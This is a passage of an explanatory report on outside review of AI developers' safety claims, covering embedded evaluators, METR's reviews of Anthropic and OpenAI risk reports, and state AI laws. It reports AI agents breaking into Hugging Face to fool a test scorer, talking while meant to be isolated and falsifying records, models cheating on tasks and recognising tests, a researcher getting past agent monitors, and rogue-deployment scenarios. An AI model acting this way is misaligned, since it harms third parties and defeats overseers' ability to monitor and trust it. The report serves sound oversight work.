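Anthropic's rules bar a reviewing organisation, its individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic, but the rules don't cover friends or former colleagues. Reviewers also shouldn't be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that earned 80% of its income from AI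 developers could arguably pass. The rules don't specify who pays for the review.

Reviewers would see nearly everything in the report. Anthropic may withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, and it says it won't cut text merely because it is sensitive. It may split the report among several reviewers by subject, though, so perhaps no outside reviewer would assess the whole report. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering follow-up questions, but it doesn't promise access to models, logs or staff, so reviewers would be assessing the report's argument rather than conducting an audit.

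The publication terms are the strongest part. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret, but Anthropic can't otherwise restrict what they publish, including complaints about its conduct during the review. Reviewers also assess the redactions and say whether any of the cut text matters to a disagreement they have with the report. Readers can then learn that an outsider who saw a redacted passage thought it was important.

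These rules don't require Anthropic to reply to reviewers. Reviewers also get the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, within a week of the board and trust receiving it. Anthropic asks for reviewers' comments within 30 days. The company says it will work toward finishing the external review before the board and trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

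### Has the review become mandatory?

The policy requires a full review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold, and is also heavily redacted. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that the redactions are heavy enough to require a review. The policy's table of company plans lists external review among the measures for that threshold without mentioning redactions. A footnote explains that the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so it should not be read as a broader promise.

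The August 2026 report didn't meet the first condition, because Anthropic hadn't concluded at the time that any of its models had crossed the threshold. Outsiders reviewed the report's sections on automated research and misalignment anyway. In October, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

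These voluntary reviews protected readers less than a mandatory one would have. Anthropic could have blocked the misalignment review, and SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Under the rules for a full review, the company could not block the review or require its approval before publication.

Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, but the announcement concerned the company's overall progress, and the policy defines "highly capable" as a property of a model. Anthropic could therefore argue that the first condition still isn't met. That would be strange, since a faster pace of progress can meet the threshold even if no single model explains that pace.

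The next regular report is due by February 2027, six months after the last. If Anthropic reads the rule narrowly, the trust can still ask for a review. But the policy allows that review to be private, so readers might never see it.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

Reviewers who see only a finished report are limited to what the developer chose to include. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer host a team of outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

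The idea of embedding outside evaluators in AI companies gained support after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual test of the final version before release couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which outsiders can't learn from the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face break-in supports the argument.

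The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised that evaluators would control what they published. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that both companies were seeking strict editorial control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

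The agreements that followed differ a good deal:

| Evaluator and developer | Team and period | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
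| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety cases | Editorial control, subject to redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

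METR has the best terms in the table. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) states in its headline that the company won't be able to silence the evaluators.

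Three weeks later, METR published its assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, a much broader right than the "narrowly defined" redactions it had described in October, though the assessment may have run under separate terms. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence important to those conclusions, and to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Anthropic could still use redactions to keep readers from checking most of what METR said.

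### How OpenAI's programme compares

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material. If the two organizations disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. That gives someone above the company's management a reason to respond, though the published terms don't require anyone to.

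Access to staff is the most disputed part. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

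Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. This right is a safeguard, but an employee who knows that Apollo will ask OpenAI to confirm an account may decide not to give it.

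Employees had recent reason to be cautious. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, private interviews are of little use if employees think they could be fired for talking.

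The four arrangements also aren't all the same kind of review. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Goodfire's work is largely supplementation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it looked a lot like contract work, though he welcomed it and considered all four evaluators good choices.

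In September, Google, Meta and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing a voluntary White House accord that calls for independent outside evaluation. A company could satisfy the accord with a narrow test by a single evaluator, which is a lower standard than employee-like access. A year earlier, the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI promised little or no outside vetting of the companies' tests. All three have since revised their frameworks, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published far more detail for outsiders to judge.

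### What ties evaluators to developers

A reviewer's most obvious tie to a developer is money. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

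Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms, because an unwelcome finding could put their joint business at risk as well as the evaluation contract.

Nonprofits can avoid this by refusing developers' money. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and office space. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That should make it much easier for METR to publish an unwelcome finding, but developers can still decline to invite an evaluator back even if they don't fund it.

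Personal ties are harder to remove. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if held to the standards for financial auditors, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

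Gyges also rejects Anthropic's comparison with bank supervisors, who work inside large banks alongside the staff. A bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. This is a strong objection to calling METR a regulator but a weaker one to relying on METR for information, because Anthropic would have to explain publicly why it had removed an evaluator it had praised.

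Evaluators seem aware that access alone isn't enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in developers' decisions. The agreements described so far deal mostly with access and publication, and much less with who selects the evaluators or who must respond to their findings.

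### The case against stronger independence

Stricter independence rules would exclude some of the people best able to do the work. The Frontier Model Forum points out that few organisations can assess leading models rigorously and securely. Many of the people who know how a model might fake good behaviour in a test have worked for a developer or have friends who do. A reviewer with no ties to the field might be impartial but fail to notice the faking.

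A shortage of qualified reviewers is a better argument for relaxing independence rules in some kinds of review than in others. Checking whether a company ran its tests on schedule, or whether the right officer approved a release, doesn't require a specialist in deceptive AI. Developers could apply strict rules to compliance reviews now and allow more exceptions for technical work. An evaluator with enough staff could also keep people with close personal ties off a particular assignment, though METR, with six people inside Anthropic, may not have many replacements.

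Outside review also creates a risk of leaks. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. But an evaluator that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target, and a leak could help competitors or people who want to misuse a model.

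Some of the proposed protections would make evaluators more dependent on developers. Reuters reports that negotiators discussed having a developer's employees watch the embedded teams, and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer would discourage staff from speaking frankly. If the second rule covered whole organisations, each evaluator would have only one developer to work with and more to lose by offending it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This would protect the material without giving the company control over the conclusions.

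The remaining objection is that outside review delays releases. If every release had to wait for a review as long as the three-month one of DeepMind's safety case, developers would fall behind competitors that didn't wait, and users would go without improvements, including safety fixes. Embedded evaluators can reduce the delay by starting during training. Developers could also reserve pre-release reviews for models near a dangerous threshold, where the Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessment is most valuable, and accept later reviews for minor updates. A few weeks' wait is reasonable for a model that might cross such a threshold, and Anthropic accepted a longer one when it delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks.

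## What reviewers with inside access have found

METR began reviewing Anthropic's unpublished safety arguments in August 2025, more than a year before the company promised to host outside evaluators. METR has generally agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but has often found that Anthropic's written argument didn't prove it.

### The pilot report

In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the uncut draft and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team. It also shared sample data from its alignment tests and the evidence it had used to rule out a higher danger threshold.

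METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its verdict would depend on. One was that Anthropic knew of no reason to think the model's written reasoning was misleading. Anthropic answered, but METR couldn't publish the answers. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview offers weak reassurance.

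The checklist did expose one mistake. Developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which works less well if training has discouraged the model from writing them down. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. This answer was not in the public text, so someone with only that text could not have questioned it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

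METR agreed that the risk was very low. It mainly disputed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought Anthropic hadn't specified which tasks were complex enough, and that the claim might not cover something as simple as recognising a test. If so, Anthropic was too confident in its alignment tests. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, but the published version lists 3 and 9 because Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points.

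METR's assessment relied partly on Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective compute behind its models had grown, which METR couldn't directly verify. Anthropic redacted those estimates from the public report, and METR counted them among the few redactions that mattered to its assessment.

### Fifteen claims about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, covers eight routes to catastrophe, including deliberately doing poor safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and interfering with decisions inside governments. Anthropic also makes four general claims about the model. METR received the full report on 11 February 2026, asked more than two dozen questions, and published its findings on 12 March.

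METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rated 15 claims on whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it.

| Claims | Number | Significant problems of reasoning | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Routes to catastrophe | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
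| General claims about the model | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

(The second row has nine claims because Anthropic also claims that low risk on all eight routes means low risk overall.)

METR found the information sufficient wherever it gave a rating, so the problems it identified were in the reasoning. It calls a problem significant if it creates meaningful doubt about a claim without overturning the report's key conclusion, and critical if it makes METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR agreed with the conclusion, so by definition it found no critical problems.

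The four general claims, with METR's verdicts, were roughly:

1. Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous goals. (Mostly agree.)
2. Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. (Agree.)
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment. (Uncertain.)
4. Opus 4.6 is limited enough that it would find ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards. (Agree, despite significant problems in the reasoning.)

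METR accepted that Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals and found none, but it wasn't sure that Anthropic would have found them if they existed. The finding is only reassuring if Anthropic would have.

METR's main reason for doubt was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios without studying in depth how often Opus 4.6 recognised them and whether that changed its behaviour. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic's assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour, so METR thought it might have missed other things too.

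The same weakness explains all three bad marks in the table's second row, because Anthropic's case for those routes relied on the alignment assessment. The eight faulty claims are therefore not all independent.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's criticisms. METR then reviewed the 3 March version in a second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and removed two significant and six minor issues from its list. It now rated seven claims as having significant reasoning problems. METR agreed with ten claims, mostly agreed with four and was still uncertain about one.

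Only the first claim improved. METR had objected that Anthropic's argument focused on one stage of training, reinforcement learning, when dangerous goals could also come from earlier stages. A developer can fix that kind of gap by rewriting the argument, but rewriting can't fix the third claim, because METR wanted experiments that Anthropic hadn't done.

METR (2026) recommends reading the first review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. This makes it useful for judging how well Anthropic argues without outside help. Most developers' safety documents are never revised with corrections from outsiders.

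### Five redactions and some private answers

Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report. METR read them all and applied four tests:

- Scope: what kind of material did Anthropic cut, and how much?
- Justification: is the stated reason for each cut the right one?
- Balance: does the cut weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing?
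- Materiality: does the missing text matter to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

Anthropic labelled four of the five cut passages as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as protecting public safety. METR thought the labels were broadly right, but it found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the public safety label. It judged that publishing any of the five would have put Anthropic at some disadvantage without helping the public much to understand the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little disadvantage. None of the cut text greatly influenced METR's conclusions.

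These tests are useful because readers can't apply them themselves. The third still depends on METR's judgement of what the public needs, and someone less sympathetic to trade secrets might judge that differently.

They also only cover text that somebody wrote and then removed. Anthropic told METR other things in private messages that had never been in the report, and METR didn't review whether they should have been. Those messages led it to drop three criticisms and soften another:

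- Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR wanted to know why, and Anthropic explained.
- METR suggested checking whether the model openly reasons about cheating when a task is impossible. Anthropic replied that it generally does.
- Anthropic had reported that one test failed to draw out the model's abilities, without giving the result. It confirmed to METR that the score was low.
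- Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that reward seeking power. It disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR downgraded this issue from significant to minor.

Anthropic privately told METR about flaws in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected mistakes.

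METR marks the criticisms it dropped as "resolved by private correspondence", so readers know where they are relying on METR's word, but they can't judge whether Anthropic's explanation was sound. In one case, Anthropic soon added information about the low-scoring test to its revised report, and METR removed that criticism altogether.

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could also redact the review or veto its publication. It made little use of this power, though METR did reword one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticeable.

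### What sixteen employees said

METR's other major objection to the Opus 4.6 report concerned the model's abilities. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey in which 16 staff judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Anthropic reported that none thought it could.

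The model's system card added that three people had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. In March, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers, and warned that the follow-up might have pressured them.

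METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covers the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. It also returns to the survey. This time Anthropic shared the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and METR had repeated the mistake in March despite its inside access.

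METR found other faults once it could read the questions. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have picked the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. At the top of the survey, Anthropic had also told staff that it was a main input to the decision about a danger threshold, and it had labelled the crucial table as being about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR had learned from its own experiments with programmers that people are bad at judging AI's effect on their work. The sample was also small, at 16 people.

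METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. These judgments are consistent, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion and a reviewer may know it is true for other reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a model can't replace researchers. A weak survey doubles the odds to 8 to 1, which leaves a 1 in 9 chance that the model can, too high to call very low. Then the public uses the model for months and no one reports it automating a scientific field. If this lack of reports is 25 times as likely for a model that can't replace researchers as for one that can, the odds rise to 200 to 1.

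METR reasoned similarly. Its agreement rested substantially on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found both meaningful but still needed the outside evidence. METR (2026) wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

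Anthropic didn't have months of public use as evidence when it decided to release the model. METR confirmed in May that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but that doesn't establish that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it in February.

METR also disputed the assumption behind the section, in which Anthropic argued that the risk was low for the time being because the model couldn't fully automate AI research. METR replied that progress might still speed up dangerously if AI ran every experiment and people only chose the direction, though it was uncertain about this.

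METR again wrote two versions of its review. In the second, it assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest", which was in the survey, to its description of the better tools. Those corrections removed one significant and one minor issue but left the survey as weak as before.

### METR's own assessment of four companies

When METR reviews a risk report, the developer has already chosen the question, so METR can show that an argument is weak but is less likely to discover a danger the developer never considered.

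METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR itself chose the question. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI.

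METR then studied the agents' abilities itself, using six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks listed in its *Progress Report* (2026). To judge what agents might attempt, it collected real incidents of misbehaviour, some of which the companies had reported privately. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations, the kind of evidence it had criticised Anthropic for relying on.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

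METR concluded that agents inside these companies in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

During the same weeks, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. The two verdicts are compatible, because a small rogue deployment that the company can shut down isn't a catastrophe. But someone who had read only that the catastrophic risk was very low would probably be surprised by the verdict on rogue deployments. A reviewer can answer the developer's question accurately and leave out what the public would most like to know.

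The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier terms. They got a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor changes in response. But each company could remove its own unpublished information, and METR flagged a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers wouldn't know if a fifth company had joined and then left.

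METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with developers, so it challenged relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests that it softened them. But readers can't learn from the report which of the four companies has the worst safeguards.

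Independent assessors still have to trust some of what companies tell them. METR thinks that monitoring a model's reasoning is likely to work, partly because the companies said they hadn't intentionally trained that reasoning to look readable. Anthropic's first answer to the pilot checklist shows that such statements can be mistaken even when a company cooperates.

### OpenAI's open-weight models

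OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Anyone can download and modify these models, and OpenAI can't recall the copies, so there was a strong case for getting outside criticism before release.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a bad actor could make the models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other downloadable models, gpt-oss might be slightly more capable in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

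METR reviewed the methods of this study. OpenAI's guidelines set an intentionally narrow scope for the recommendations. METR (2025) made 17, which reached the researchers and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. METR was better placed than a reviewer commenting on a finished report, because its criticism could reach people involved in safety decisions. It did not publish its summary until 23 October, 11 weeks after the release, and OpenAI had to approve the text.

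The number of recommendations doesn't show how much the review achieved. OpenAI could accept 16 of them and decline the one that mattered, such as a request to try harder to make the model dangerous. Readers can compare METR's summary with OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) to judge whether any recommendation OpenAI declined could have changed the result.

### The Hugging Face investigation

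After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026, the company invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done and why. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based mainly on about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

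OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the investigators back and supplied more data twice, first after they raised questions about how it had put the data together, and again after they noted that the data was incomplete. On the third visit, they learned that they had misunderstood a term that appeared throughout the messages. A reviewer who gets one delivery of documents and a deadline has no chance to make that kind of correction.

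METR found that around 1,200 agents had communicated when they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the answers.

The evidence had unusual weaknesses. The records were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified passages in about 7% of the records that METR evaluated, though all the falsification it saw was on a small scale.

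OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, excluding earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. It could also redact any unpublished information, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to run its analysis.

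The excluded subjects include those that reflect most on OpenAI's management. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test, and that the company didn't discover its agents were responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack. Those facts come from OpenAI's 37-page report, which METR didn't see before publication, and checking that report was outside METR's remit.

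Hugging Face had published its own account on 29 July, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. It had its own records of the break-in, so it didn't need OpenAI's permission. Forlini found OpenAI's report notably less technical, and noted that it omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. Outsiders rarely have a source like Hugging Face, and when a model misbehaves only inside the company that built it, that company holds all the records.

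According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require running the models involved, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. METR had some of this access at OpenAI, but it couldn't have traced the behaviour back to training because OpenAI had put the training incidents out of scope.

### Has a review ever stopped a release?

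None of these reviews stopped a release, and most of them couldn't have. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks when METR published its first review of the model, and for months when it published the second. METR deliberately didn't tie its four-company assessment to any release. OpenAI could have held back gpt-oss after METR's recommendations, but it released the model.

That doesn't prove the reviews were ineffective. If the models were safe enough, even a perfect reviewer would have cleared them all. A developer might also delay a model because of private criticism and never say so. To learn whether a review can stop a release, the public would need a record of a reviewer objecting before release and of what the developer did next.

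The reviewers' freedom to publish has varied as much as their access:

| Subject | Published | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss study | October 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Anthropic's pilot report | October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 report | March 2026 | Anthropic could veto; METR reworded one point |
| Automated research section | May 2026 | Anthropic could veto; it redacted nothing |
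| Four-company assessment | May 2026 | No approval; each company could remove its own information or leave |
| Hugging Face incident | August 2026 | OpenAI could redact any unpublished information |

METR has accepted Anthropic's main conclusion every time, and it depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access, which could discourage criticism. But METR also wrote that one of Anthropic's reports didn't adequately support its own conclusion, in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed but didn't. METR's criticisms are therefore better evidence of its candour than its agreements are, and readers who look only at a review's overall conclusion will miss them.

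Hardly anyone else has done this work in public, and only companies that agreed to a review have been reviewed. As of October 2026, METR's *Featured Research* page listed seven partnership projects that examined something other than a single model's abilities. Four were only about Anthropic, two were only about OpenAI, and one covered the group of four companies. xAI has given METR access to models, but the page lists no assessment of xAI.

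Even at Anthropic, outside review has depended on management's invitation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August risk report but hadn't done so when thezvi wrote about it. He thought the Trust should at least request one next time. In its May 2026 report, METR tentatively planned another assessment of several companies for late 2026. METR considers regular assessments of whole companies much more promising for assessing misalignment risk than reviews of a single model at release.

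## What laws and agreements require

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California and New York also regulate AI safety documents but do not require independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois SB 315 begin in January 2028. In September 2026 California also passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors, not developers. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and no law backs it.

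| Rule | Named authors | Declared interests | Cited evidence | Explained selection | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | No | Summaries of risk assessments and results | No | Developer reports how far outsiders were involved |
| New York RAISE Act | No | The developer's main owners | Similar to SB 53 | No | No audit required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors only | Auditors, and the developer's main owners | As SB 53, in machine-readable form | Auditors' methods only | Annual compliance audit |
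| California SB 813 | No | Auditors only | Auditors' methods | No | Optional |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors sign a statement | Auditors must avoid conflicts | No | No | Regulated but not required |
| EU code | No | No | Detailed, but mainly for the regulator | Partly | Outside testing of models, with two exceptions |
| White House accord | No | No | No | No | Promised but not defined |

No rule requires a developer to name the people who wrote a safety document or to declare what those people stand to gain. Illinois will require auditors to disclose this information about the people who check a developer's compliance.

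Current rules require little explanation of how developers choose what to assess and report. Developers that sign the EU code describe to the regulator how they identified the risks they assessed, but none of the rules clearly requires a developer to publish how many tests it ran and how many it left out.

### California: write a framework and follow it

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

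A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, internal governance and the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The law sets no minimum for any of them, so a developer could probably meet the third-party requirement by describing a very modest role for outside assessors.

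The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The developer would meet the last requirement by stating that METR tested the model for ten days, and apparently also by stating that no outsiders were involved.

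A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law doesn't define a material change or require a list of changes, so one general justification might cover dozens of changes. This gap is significant because, in their own accounts of the revisions Zhu studied, developers omitted or only vaguely described 64% of material changes.

Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Nobody outside the company has to check that the redactions were necessary.

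The public also doesn't see developers' assessments of models they use only internally. Large developers send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

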